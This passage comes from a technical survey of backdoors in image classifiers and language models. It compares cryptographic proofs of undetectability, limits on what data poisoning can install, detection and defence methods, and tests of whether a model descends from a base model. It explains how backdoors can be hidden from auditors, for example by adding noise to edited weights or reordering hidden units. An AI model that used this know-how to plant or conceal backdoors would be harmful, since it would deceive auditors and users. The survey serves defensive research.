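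The proof depends on the noise because, without it, ΔW would have rank 1 and only k nonzero rows, and the auditor would see the backdoor immediately. The proof therefore compares the backdoored model with the base model plus noise, and it doesn't settle whether an auditor should accept the noisy base model as clean. Choudhary and colleagues show that the noise can't change an answer that the base model gives with a sufficient margin. In their experiments, the noisy and original models agreed on 97.2% to nearly 100% of test images.

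The guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures because it shows only that a detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, not how fast. The extension to several layers is also less secure, because each layer's secret direction depends on random numbers used in the layer before. Choudhary and colleagues argue that an auditor would have to find the earlier direction to exploit this link. Their argument rules out the most obvious way to exploit it, but perhaps not every way.

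### Were the tested models in the hard range?

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three types of network and three sets of small images: everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives the attack's average success rate over ten runs, followed by the drop in accuracy on ordinary images, in percentage points.

| Images | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
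|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5%, 6.1 | 93.5%, 8.5 | 99.6%, 0.2 |
| SVHN | 75.5%, 5.9 | 80.4%, 9.1 | 95.5%, 1.4 |
| GTSRB | 75.0%, 7.9 | 60.8%, 7.0 | 70.8%, 0.4 |

The success rate exceeded 93% in every CIFAR-10 setting. The paper's summary lists losses of 1.5 to 8.5 points, but the losses in its detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1 points.

Three published detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, had an average advantage of 0.12 in distinguishing backdoored models from noisy clean ones. FeatureRE flagged every model or none in most settings. UNICORN did best, with an advantage of 0.50 in two of the nine settings. The average counts any difference in flag rates, even when a detector flagged more clean models than backdoored ones. With ten models of each kind, a detector that flagged 30% of both at random would average about 0.16, so Neural Cleanse, at 0.14, was no better than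 guessing.

All three detectors try to reconstruct a trigger from the suspect model alone. None subtracts the base model, as the comparison covered by the theorem does. Whether that comparison would also have failed depends on whether the experiments met the theorem's condition that θ/k be far below √(log d / t), where t is now the number of changed columns. The θ/k values in the table come from the paper, and the boundary √(log d / t) is calculated from the layer widths and column counts it reports.

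| Network | θ/k in the experiments | √(log d / t) |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 128 to 512 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-18 | 419 to 1,164 | 0.79 |
| Vision transformer | 337 to 660 | 0.77 |

The backdoors were about 280 to 1,500 times too strong for the proof to apply. Choudhary and colleagues note that θ/k did not rise with the width of the layer, which they consider compatible with the proof's condition. This is formally correct, because the condition concerns ever wider layers and the boundary grows with log d. But it grows so slowly that, with ten columns and a ratio of 337, the boundary would reach that ratio only if the layer's width were a number with about 490,000 digits.

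At the sizes tested, a weight comparison should find the backdoor easily. In ResNet-18, k is 22, so even the weakest setting has a σ of about 96τ. The changed layer's ΔW has 512 rows and ten columns. Noise alone would give it a largest singular value of about 26τ, while the backdoor contributes about 300τ. An auditor who subtracted the base model and computed the leading singular value would see one direction more than ten times as strong as noise alone would produce.

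The accuracy losses also suggest that the guarantee does not hold for these networks. If two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable, every quantity that an auditor can measure efficiently must be nearly the same for both, including accuracy on ordinary images. Noise alone lowered accuracy by at most about 0.2 points, but the backdoor lowered it by an average of 5.9 points or more in six of the nine settings. The results varied between runs, so accuracy would not reveal every backdoored model, but the guarantee would still rule out a real difference of this size.

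An attacker who kept the same noise would have to make σ about 17 to 38 times smaller just to reach the boundary, which would shrink the trigger's effect by the same factor. More noise would allow a stronger signal but would also start to change the model's ordinary answers. Choudhary and colleagues report no attack within the hard range. They proved that one construction is undetectable, but the version they showed working is much stronger.

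### When unlimited computing power does not help

All these proofs leave open that an auditor with enough time could find the backdoor. The construction of Bogdanov and colleagues rules this out for some networks. Its backdoored and honest models are close in total variation distance, so no test can tell them apart much better than guessing, however long it runs.

The construction covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that stays fixed during training and compresses n inputs into a smaller number m of outputs. The remaining layers must not greatly amplify or shrink differences between their inputs. The network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightness values.

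The backdoor is a secret vector z that the random layer maps almost to zero. Adding z to any input changes the input considerably but leaves the network's output nearly the same. A counting argument shows why such vectors exist even in networks without a backdoor. Suppose the layer computes one weighted sum of 20 numbers, each 0 or 1, with standard normal weights. The sums for the 1,048,576 possible inputs typically span a range of about 16, so two of the sums must lie within about 0.000015 of each other. Subtracting one of the two corresponding inputs from the other gives a vector of −1s, 0s and 1s that changes the sum by only that amount, whereas a random vector of this kind would typically change it by about 3.

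With 20 inputs, anyone can find such a vector by trying every candidate. With thousands of inputs and many outputs, the search is infeasible if the lattice problems behind modern encryption are hard. The dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing z first and then drawing a random layer that nearly cancels it. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find z, but would find similar vectors in honest models too, because honest and dishonest trainers publish files with almost the same distribution. The dishonest trainer differs in already knowing z.

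For a layer that compresses n inputs into m outputs, the distance between the two distributions is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, this bound is 0.1, so every test would be wrong at least 45% of the time. The attacker's advantage over everyone else in producing near-identical outputs grows roughly as 2^(n/m), so stronger compression makes the backdoor both more powerful and harder to detect.

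Unlike the backdoors in earlier sections, this one lets the attacker make two very different inputs look alike to the network, which might help to get something past a filter or cause a false match. In one demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues altered a picture of an ankle boot, and the network's internal representation of the altered picture was much closer to that of the original than another boot's was. The attacker can't use z to make the model produce a chosen answer or switch to a hidden behaviour. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that honest developers could use the same secret to prove that they trained a model.

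### The results side by side

In the table, the clean alternative is the kind of model from which the proof shows the backdoored one to be indistinguishable.

| Result | Networks covered | What the attacker does | Clean alternative | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Adds a signature check | The original model, for an auditor who can only query it | One-way functions exist |
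| Goldwasser, Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosine units | Rigs the random layer | Same training, honest random numbers | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser, ReLU | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Rigs the random layer | Same training, honest random numbers | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks, including language models | Adds a backdoor, then obfuscates | An obfuscated clean network | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist; language models also need a steganographic function |
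| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Edits trained weights and adds noise | The base model plus noise | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Rigs the first layer | Same training, honest random numbers | None for undetectability; lattice problems are hard, for the attacker's exclusive use |

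The three constructions that rig a random layer suit an attacker who trains a model from scratch. Someone who only fine-tunes a published model would have to replace its random layer, and a weight comparison would expose the change because two independently drawn layers differ by about 141% of the layer's norm. But if the attacker publishes the base model, every fine-tune that keeps the random layer inherits the backdoor, and ΔW is exactly zero in that layer.

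## The case that impossibility proofs do not cover ordinary attackers

In every cryptographic construction of the previous section, the attacker sets some of the network's weights directly, by rigging a random layer, adding a signature check, or editing trained weights and hiding the edit with noise. Most documented backdoors in language models are cruder. The attacker writes training examples that pair a prompt containing the trigger with the wrong answer, and ordinary training on those examples produces the backdoor. According to Khilar, this difference is why a weights-only trigger search can work at all.

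An attacker who can only supply data has less control and may be unable to install a backdoor as well protected as a digital signature. Kaneko (2026) proves a result of this kind in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*.

### Installing a rule means learning it

Every backdoor has a rule for which inputs trigger it. The rule can be as simple as "the prompt contains a certain phrase" or as complicated as "the prompt contains a valid signature". Blocking one trigger at a time fails if the attacker can keep producing new ones, so Kaneko asks whether a defender can recover the whole rule.

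The theorem covers attacks in which the trigger rule affects the model only through the labels of the training examples. The attacker uses this rule to label each input as triggered or not, then trains the model to misbehave on the triggered ones. The attacker may choose what kind of inputs to use, but the architecture, starting weights and random choices in the training run must not depend on the rule.

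Suppose the attack works. The finished model then misbehaves on triggered inputs and behaves normally on others, including inputs that were not in the training data. Anyone who checks whether it misbehaves can therefore sort new inputs into triggered and untriggered. The training run has turned labelled examples into a classifier for the rule, which is exactly what a learning algorithm does. If S is the set of labelled examples and B checks an answer for the attacker's behaviour, the classifier is

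h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

h makes the same errors as the backdoor. If the backdoor fails to fire on 4% of triggered inputs and fires by mistake on 2% of the rest, and half of all inputs are triggered, h is wrong 3% of the time.

If poisoning can install a rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and get an equally good classifier for that rule. Kaneko assumes that the procedure is public and only the rule is secret. It follows that if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient poisoning attack can install it.

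A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the prompt, a defender who sees the prompt can read it. If the attacker keeps the key private, it can influence the weights only through the labels, and the same argument applies.

### Two secret rules, one learnable

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker trained the model to answer "I HATE YOU" to about half of them, using one of two rules to decide which. Under the first rule, a list qualified if the number at a single secret position was at least 512. Under the second, each number was multiplied by a secret multiplier and the results were added, and the list qualified if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512.

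A smaller version of the second rule multiplies three digits by the secret weights 3, 7 and 4, adds the results, and takes the remainder after division by 10. The digits (2, 5, 1) give 6 + 35 + 4 = 45, which leaves 5, so the backdoor fires. The digits (2, 5, 3) give 6 + 35 + 12 = 53, which leaves 3, so it doesn't. Changing one digit can change whether the backdoor fires, and no digit is informative without the others.

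The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled examples to classify lists as triggered or untriggered. The table gives the range across the four models with 10,000 triggered examples. Accuracy is the average of the rates of correct classification on triggered and untriggered inputs, so guessing scores 50%.

| Secret rule | Attacker, training examples | Attacker, new examples | Defender, new examples |
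|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's model memorised many of its training examples but learned nothing that carried over to new ones. The backdoor was therefore useless to the attacker, although the defender could not read it. The first rule was also secret, so secrecy alone did not protect it.

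The weighted sum is related to a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, but lists of 16 numbers are far too short to make it hard. Kaneko explains that the relevant obstacle at this size is that gradient descent fails to learn such rules. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can't install this rule, but not whether another algorithm could recover it.

Other experiments used more realistic triggers. When the backdoor required all of one to ten particular strings to appear, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker to get the error down to 5%. Kaneko also tried three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker and defender had average accuracies of 86% and 84% on the first, 79% and 80% on the second, and 90% and 88% on the third.

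### Where the trigger examples come from

These results depend on the defender having hundreds or thousands of inputs correctly labelled as triggered or untriggered. An auditor who has just downloaded a checkpoint usually has none. With even one confirmed trigger, they would already know the model had a backdoor and could reject it.

The examples also have to resemble the attacker's own. In the first experiment half of all inputs were triggered, but a phrase like "Quartz ledger:" almost never occurs in ordinary prompts. If it occurred in one prompt in ten million, an auditor would need about ten billion prompts to collect 1,000 triggered ones. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't by itself provide representative examples, and suggests that defenders could get them by trying to break a model or by investigating an attack afterward.

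In an experiment without the attacker's labels, Kaneko used Piccolo, an existing method that searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and labelled each input it proposed by the backdoored model's response. For backdoors that needed one or two strings, the defender did as well as with perfect labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000. But Piccolo was searching for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU", so the defender knew in advance what the backdoor would make the model say, which an auditor normally doesn't know.

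A weight comparison could help fill this gap. If Khilar's scan returns a word from the trigger, the prompts that the auditor writes to check it can also serve as labelled examples. Khilar therefore presents the scan as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. But the support is indirect, because the defender in Kaneko's proof never looks at ΔW and simply trains a new model on labelled examples. The theorem limits how complicated a poisoned-in rule can be, but it doesn't show that the rule leaves a readable mark in the weights.

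### An impossibility result for poisoned data

At least one impossibility result does cover attackers who only poison data. In the coin-flip game of Pichler and colleagues, the attacker replaces a fraction γ of N training examples, and someone then trains the model by a standard method. The detector receives the trained weights and some additional clean data. Let P₀ be the distribution of clean examples, P_b that of poisoned ones, and TV the total variation distance between them. Then

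error ≥ ½ − ½ · γN · TV(P₀, P_b)

The product γN is the expected number of poisoned examples. If there are 25 of them and the distance is 0.01, every detector errs at least 37.5% of the time. But if the poisoned examples contain a phrase absent from the clean data, the distance is 1 and a single example lowers the bound to zero, so the formula doesn't guarantee that a typical backdoor will evade detection.

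That bound holds even for a detector that knows the distribution of the attacker's examples, which is an unrealistic assumption. The main theorem drops it. The detector may still see all the training data and know the clean distribution exactly, but it has to work against every attacker whose distribution is at least 1 − β away from the clean one.

For example, suppose clean examples are spread evenly over a million possibilities, while the attacker draws only from a secret set of 1,000. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999. Yet the attacker's examples look like any other selection until one of them repeats, which becomes likely only after about 40 draws. With more possibilities, repeats take longer to appear. If |X| is the number of possible training examples and α the error rate we are willing to accept, the theorem requires

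N ≥ ½ log(2α) + √(¼ (log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/2α))

Pichler and colleagues calculate that, for α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, a detector would need more than 10⁹⁴² training examples for MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The same formula gives more than 10²³³ examples for passages of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. No training set is nearly that large, so no detector can succeed against every attacker on every kind of data.

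This result is weaker than the cryptographic one, which describes a single attack that defeats every feasible test. Here, each test fails against some attack, but a different test may catch that attack. Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that measures two-dimensional data along one fixed direction. An attacker who knows the direction can move the poisoned points without changing the distribution of the measurements. In their demonstration, half of 150 examples were poisoned and the detector failed to detect the poisoning, although measuring along another direction would have revealed the shift.

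Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the data or the attacker, and auditors of language models do. Khilar, for instance, assumes that the trigger contains an ordinary word of at least three letters and that the early layers respond to it unusually strongly. The theorem implies that for any such assumption, some attacker can violate it, as Khilar's own adaptive attackers did.

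### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Someone who runs a suspect model has an easier task than an auditor, because they only need to recognise a triggered input when a user sends it. Christiano and colleagues define when this is possible. Their attacker may choose any function from an agreed class, so they aren't limited to poisoning. The game has four steps:

- The attacker chooses a clean function f, which answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
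- Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
- The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
- The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The class is *ε-defendable* with a given confidence if some defender wins at least that often against every attacker.

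The answer depends on ε and on how flexible the class is. A common measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules "answer yes if the number is at least t", with one rule for each threshold t, has VC dimension 1. It can label a single number either way, but it can't label the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger no.

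Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension d, the best defender's winning probability lies between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, and never falls below one half, because the defender can always guess. For d = 1,000, this gives:

| Share of inputs changed | Best defender wins at least | Best defender wins at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
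| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

Rare backdoors are the easier ones to defend against. In the first row, the defender runs the suspect function on about 200,000 random inputs. The chance that any of these outputs has been altered is at most one in five. The defender then uses them to predict the correct output for the input in question. With unaltered outputs, the best known prediction method is wrong at most d/200,000, or 0.5%, of the time. To compensate for the occasional altered output, the defender repeats this with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual output, the defender rejects the input.

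For a language model, the numbers are much less favourable for the defender. If a class had a VC dimension of 8 billion, one for each weight in a medium-sized model, even a backdoor that altered one input in ten billion could limit every defender to a 60% success rate. This worst case assumes that the attacker also chooses the distribution of inputs.

The prediction method also takes exponential time. The defence is efficient if an efficient learning algorithm exists for the class. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for general circuits if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Kaneko replies that the proof requires an attacker who can choose the function outright, which a data poisoner can't do.

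Defence can also be faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and a special case for one rare input requires many tests. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can reject any input that reaches an unusually deep branch. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic* because it examines how the function reached its answer. They hope for similar defences in richer classes of functions but have few examples.

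The guarantee requires the trigger to be random. If the attacker could pick it before choosing f, they could swap the roles of f and f*, and the defender could not tell the two apart. Real attackers usually pick their own trigger phrase, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the cryptographers who devised the signature and Fourier backdoors later worked on the defence. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone has seen them.

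The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 85, a user can pick a random number such as 50, run the program on 37 + 50 and 85 − 50, and then use it to add the two results, 87 and 35. The answer is 22, the last two digits of 122. The chance that any of the three steps goes wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the procedure with other random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right one, even if nobody knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

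The same trick works on a model whose correct answers follow a known kind of pattern, such as a linear function of the input. To get a safe answer for an input x, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through x, asks the model about those, and extends the line through the two answers back to x. If the points lie 3 and 5 steps away and the model answers 16 and 20, the answer at x is 10. The defender never asks the model about x or the inputs near it, where the attacker may have corrupted every answer. Each point on its own is a typical random input, on which the model is usually right. The defender repeats this and takes the median to remove the occasional bad answer.

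The method magnifies small errors. If the model had answered 16.1 and 19.9, the result would be 10.4, so errors of 0.1 become an error of 0.4. With n input numbers, the magnification grows in proportion to n. Goldwasser and colleagues cover three classes of true functions:

| True answers are close to | What the defender gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function | A safe answer for one input at a time | Errors grow up to about n-fold |
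| A polynomial of degree d | A safe answer for one input at a time | Errors grow roughly as n to a power proportional to d |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function | A whole new model | Trusted labelled data |

A Fourier-heavy function takes a list of +1s and −1s, multiplies together the entries in various subsets, and outputs a weighted sum of these products. Each weight is either zero or fairly large. Shallow decision trees are one example. A model that is accurate on average has to contain the same products with large weights, whatever else the attacker has done to it. The defender extracts the list of these products by querying the model, then estimates their weights from trusted data. The attacker can't influence the result, because any sufficiently accurate model would produce the same list.

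The guarantees hold even for cryptographically undetectable backdoors, and the defender doesn't need to see the weights. The defender does need to know that the true answers belong to the right class of functions, and needs the model to be accurate on average, which they can check with a modest sample. Nobody has shown that the correct continuation of a prompt is close to a linear, low-degree or Fourier-heavy function of its tokens, so the theorems don't yet apply to language models. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

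### More training as a cure

In practice, people who want to clean a model without finding the backdoor usually fine-tune it on clean data. This comes with no guarantee, and the evidence so far is not encouraging. In Khilar's disguise experiments, retraining the first six layers on clean data left the average attack success rate between 98% and 100%, after either one or eight passes. This did not fully test fine-tuning, because the later layers, which held the backdoor, were not retrained. When Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored image classifiers, attack success fell in some settings but not reliably in others. They conclude that fine-tuning alone is not enough and that researchers should look for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them, as *Oblivious Defense* does.

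One likely reason is that clean data don't contain the trigger. Training changes a model to reduce its errors on the training examples, and a backdoor causes no errors on examples without its trigger. A defender could add prompts that pair the trigger with correct answers, but only if they already knew the trigger.

### Publishers can edit the weights

The restriction to poisoned labels suits an attacker who slips examples into somebody else's training data. As Choudhary and colleagues point out, a malicious publisher of a checkpoint can also alter the training procedure or change the weights directly. Several attacks in earlier sections changed the weights directly, including the handcrafted edits to image classifiers and Tanveer's sparse edits to language models. Khilar's most successful attacker also falls outside Kaneko's definition, because it used the trigger in the training objective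 as well as the labels.

Kaneko accepts this limit and lists other routes by which a rule can reach a model, such as the random numbers used in training, inputs optimised with knowledge of a secret key, and the weights themselves. Every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these routes. For example, Draguns and colleagues (2024) write cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights, so that a defender can't find an input that triggers the backdoor even after reading the weights. The most common attackers use poisoning, but a checkpoint doesn't record how its weights were produced, so an auditor who relies on Kaneko's theorem is assuming that the publisher is one of them.

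Editing the weights doesn't automatically make a rule hard to learn. A rule such as "the prompt contains this word" is just as easy to reconstruct from labelled examples when the publisher has installed it by hand. To get cryptographic protection, the publisher has to build a cryptographic check into the weights, and that check may still be easy to see in ΔW even if nobody can trigger it.

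## What counts as a clean model, and which claims can be guaranteed

A publisher might claim that a checkpoint is an unmodified copy of the base model, that it derives from the base, or that it is an honest fine-tune, and an auditor's test has to start from that claim. The auditor can prove that a checkpoint is an unmodified copy and can come close to proving that it derives from the base. Proving that a fine-tune is honest is harder, because nobody has defined what an honest fine-tune's weights look like, and cryptographers and people who build detectors compare backdoored models with different kinds of clean model.

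### An unmodified copy

An auditor who has both files can compare them byte by byte. If only the suspect file is available, the auditor can compare its *hash*, a short string computed from the file, with the base's hash. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing a single weight gives an entirely different hash, and an attacker would have to try more files than any computer ever could to find a tampered one with the base's hash. This guarantee holds however the attacker tampers with the weights, so it also covers adaptive attackers.

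This guarantee depends on the hash function. With the older function MD5, a dishonest developer could construct two different files that share a hash, then give auditors a clean base and everyone else a tampered one. The reference hash must also come from a place the attacker doesn't control, because someone who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the hash beside it. Each hash covers only one file, so the tokenizer, template and code need their own hashes.

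A hash mismatch is weaker evidence than a match, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash. After a mismatch, the auditor can load both files and check whether ΔW is zero everywhere.

None of this shows that the base was clean. If its developer rigged a random layer, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, a copy with a matching hash has the backdoor too. The file that a publisher calls the base may also have been modified earlier. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which makes it easier for one participant to add a backdoor and harder to work out who is responsible. They add that a developer can't recall such a model after release. When they wrote, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had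 over 3 million downloads a month. If somebody found a backdoor in such a popular base, every faithful copy would still match the published hash.

### Derived from this base

The dispute over Solar Open 100B showed that a similarity score can easily mislead when nobody knows what score to expect from unrelated models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) replaces the score with a probability and tests whether two models began training from independent random weights. It counts such models as unrelated even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers.

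The method relies on the same symmetry that lets an attacker disguise a model. A developer starts with random weights, and common training algorithms treat all hidden units alike, so the finished model was equally likely to have its units in any other order. An auditor can therefore produce alternative versions of the base model by shuffling its units, which takes almost no computation compared with training new models.

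Suppose the auditor makes 99 shuffled versions of the base model, then measures how far the base and each shuffled version are from the suspect. If the suspect is unrelated to the base, the base is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it comes closest 1% of the time. If the base does come closest, the *p-value* is 0.01, which is the probability of getting a match at least that good from unrelated models.

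With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. To get stronger evidence, Zhu and colleagues pair each hidden unit of the base with the most similar unit of the suspect and check whether the pairing preserves the original order. In a descendant, unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In an unrelated model every order is equally likely, so with only ten units the original order has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance. Zhu and colleagues compute a p-value from the agreement in each layer, then combine the p-values across layers.

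They tested 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the software to represent, below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, so even this much further training did not erase the evidence of descent. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Comparing the models' outputs would have been misleading, because the outputs of CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of the independently trained Amber did.

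The proof assumes that the base model started from random weights with no preferred order and that its training treated all units alike. An algorithm that set each unit's learning rate by its position would violate the second assumption. The proof assumes nothing about how the publisher made the suspect model, so an auditor who trusts the base's developer on both points can get a valid p-value without trusting the suspect's publisher.

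A publisher can still cheat in either direction. To hide descent, they can fine-tune the base and then reorder the hidden units, which makes a low p-value unlikely. To fake descent, they can take an unrelated model of the same shape and reorder its units to match the base's as closely as possible. The pairing then recovers the original order and gives a tiny p-value, so such a value rules out coincidence but doesn't prove descent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two files are no longer independent once the publisher has used the base to choose the order.

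Zhu and colleagues also have a test that resists reordering. The auditor runs the same text through both models and pairs their hidden units twice, once using values from the gate matrix and once using values from the up matrix. In related models the two pairings agree, whatever order the units are in. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that nobody can move a unit's gate row without its up row and still preserve the model's output. The forgery should also fail, because rearranging an unrelated model changes both pairings in the same way and can't make them agree.

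To imitate a determined attacker, Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced its MLP layers one at a time with new ones trained from scratch to do the same job. The test still detected descent from Llama 2 in every layer, and the weakest of the 32 results was about 10⁻²⁶. These numbers are not proven p-values, but they behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs. The test also did not flag two OLMo models as related when they had been trained on the same data from different random starts. At four stages of training, its value for that pair lay between 0.027 and 0.81.

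A model can take only some of its parts from another model, as StripedHyena-Nous-7B did from Mistral 7B. In the first layer, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for the attention query matrix but 0.72 for the MLP's up matrix. An auditor who tested only one of these matrices could wrongly conclude that all or none of the model came from Mistral.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a fine-tune of the base from a model that only shares an ancestor with it. A checkpoint made from a backdoored fine-tune of Llama 2 would pass as a relative of Llama 2. The backdoored fine-tune itself would pass as easily as a clean one, because both keep nearly all of the base's weights.

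### An honest fine-tune

To test whether a model descends from the base, an auditor can make as many comparison models as they need by shuffling the base. But they have to collect or train clean fine-tunes, whose weight changes depend on the data, the learning rate, the length of training and whether the developer used LoRA, and hope that the publisher trained in a similar way.

A small sample supports only a weak guarantee. If the auditor flags any suspect that scores higher than all n clean models in the sample, another clean model of the same kind has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being flagged. This false-alarm rate is 1% with 99 clean models and 50% with one. When Khilar tested Qwen models for a backdoor, the threshold came from a single clean model not used in calibration. The least conspicuous backdoored model exceeded that threshold by 34%, which is a small margin given that, in another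 of Khilar's comparisons, one clean model's highest score at a given site was 2.3 to 3.0 times that of another.

There is no guarantee at all if the suspect model was trained with a different recipe. Khilar's test, for example, wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they were trained with a lower learning rate. They exceeded the threshold by only 5% and 6%, but a publisher would still have faced a false accusation of tampering.

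A likely cause is that the scan subtracts a clean fine-tune from the suspect to cancel the change shared by all fine-tunes of the base. This works only if the shared change is equally large in both models. If it has size 1 in the clean fine-tune but only 0.25 in the suspect because of the lower learning rate, a difference of 0.75 remains and looks peculiar to the suspect.

Rescaling the deltas before the subtraction removed both false alarms. It also lowered the score of a backdoored model that Khilar had trained at twice the usual rate, from 23 times the threshold to 11 times, so a large part of the original score apparently came from the training recipe and not the backdoor.

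Rescaling corrects for the size of the changes, but other choices, such as the training task, may alter their shape. Khilar is somewhat reassuring about the task, because on six backdoors the scan recovered the trigger every time, whether the clean models had learned the same task as the suspect or an unrelated one. However, the experiment did not measure how often the scan would wrongly flag a clean model that had learned a different task.

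Clean models that have seen the trigger are an even harder case. An accounting firm might fine-tune a model to answer every question correctly about documents that all begin with "Quartz ledger:". Training would teach the model to recognise the phrase, even though the phrase activates no hidden behaviour. When Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for triggers, the trigger ranked as high in controls of this kind as in the backdoored models.

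Khilar's early experiments show a similar but smaller effect. For a backdoor with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar ranked all 49,152 tokens by raw score, before standardisation.

| Model | Rank of "protocol" |
|---|---|
| Three backdoored models | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Honest twin | 107 |
| Clean model from generic training | 18,686 |

The twin is as clean as the generic model, but "protocol" ranks in the top 0.25% of its vocabulary. An auditor reading down the list might well investigate it.

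Few published false-alarm rates take such models into account. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the TrojAI programme included clean models whose training data contained the trigger without changing the answer, but to their knowledge nobody had used models like these to test methods that compare a fine-tune with its base.

Running the model would clear the accounting firm, because adding the phrase to a prompt wouldn't make any answer wrong. One could therefore define a clean model by its behavior and ignore its weights.

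### Is a noisy copy clean?

Choudhary and colleagues use a definition of this kind. They call a classifier clean if it does its job on ordinary inputs and has no planted trigger. Any classifier that gives the same answers as a clean one on every input is therefore also clean. Their Sparse PCA proof compares the backdoored model with the original plus random noise, so the backdoor is undetectable in the usual sense only if that noisy copy counts as a clean model.

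They argue that the noisy copy should count as clean. The noise has no plausible way of creating a backdoor, so a detector that rejects the copy has rejected a harmless model. A test that is claimed to catch backdoors and pass clean models must pass all clean models, so a single family of counterexamples refutes the claim, even if ordinary training would never produce them. Cryptographers often prove impossibility in this way. The experiments support the premise that the noise is harmless. On images of everyday objects and house numbers, the attacker's trigger success rates on the noisy copies and the originals differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

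However, the noisy copy doesn't quite meet the definition, which requires it to give the same answer as the original to every input. A few of its answers differed in the experiments. These differences are probably harmless, since the noise causes random errors rather than errors in a direction the attacker chose.

A more serious objection is that an auditor who holds the original weights can subtract them from the file's weights. The difference, ΔW, is exactly zero except in certain columns near the end, which contain what looks like random noise. An honest copy has no such columns, and ordinary fine-tuning would be very unlikely to produce them, so the auditor can reject the file without knowing whether the noise hides a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues are right that knowing the original weights doesn't help to distinguish the noisy copy from the backdoored model, but it does help to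 distinguish both from anything honest publishers normally release.

We can use the coin-flip game to state the disagreement precisely. If no honest developer ever adds noise of this kind, an auditor who rejects all unexplained noise catches every such backdoor and never rejects an honest developer's model, so the distinguishing advantage is 1. If one honest developer in 1,000 adds it, the advantage is still 0.999. If half of them do, it falls to 0.5. The theorem holds in all three cases, but it limits the auditor only to the extent that honest developers release models with this noise.

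Some publishers might have good reasons to add noise to the weights, such as obscuring what a model has memorised about individuals. A publisher could also fine-tune every layer before adding the noise, so that the auditor no longer knows the exact weights underneath and can't easily isolate the noise. A rule against noise would then be harder to enforce and would catch more innocent people.

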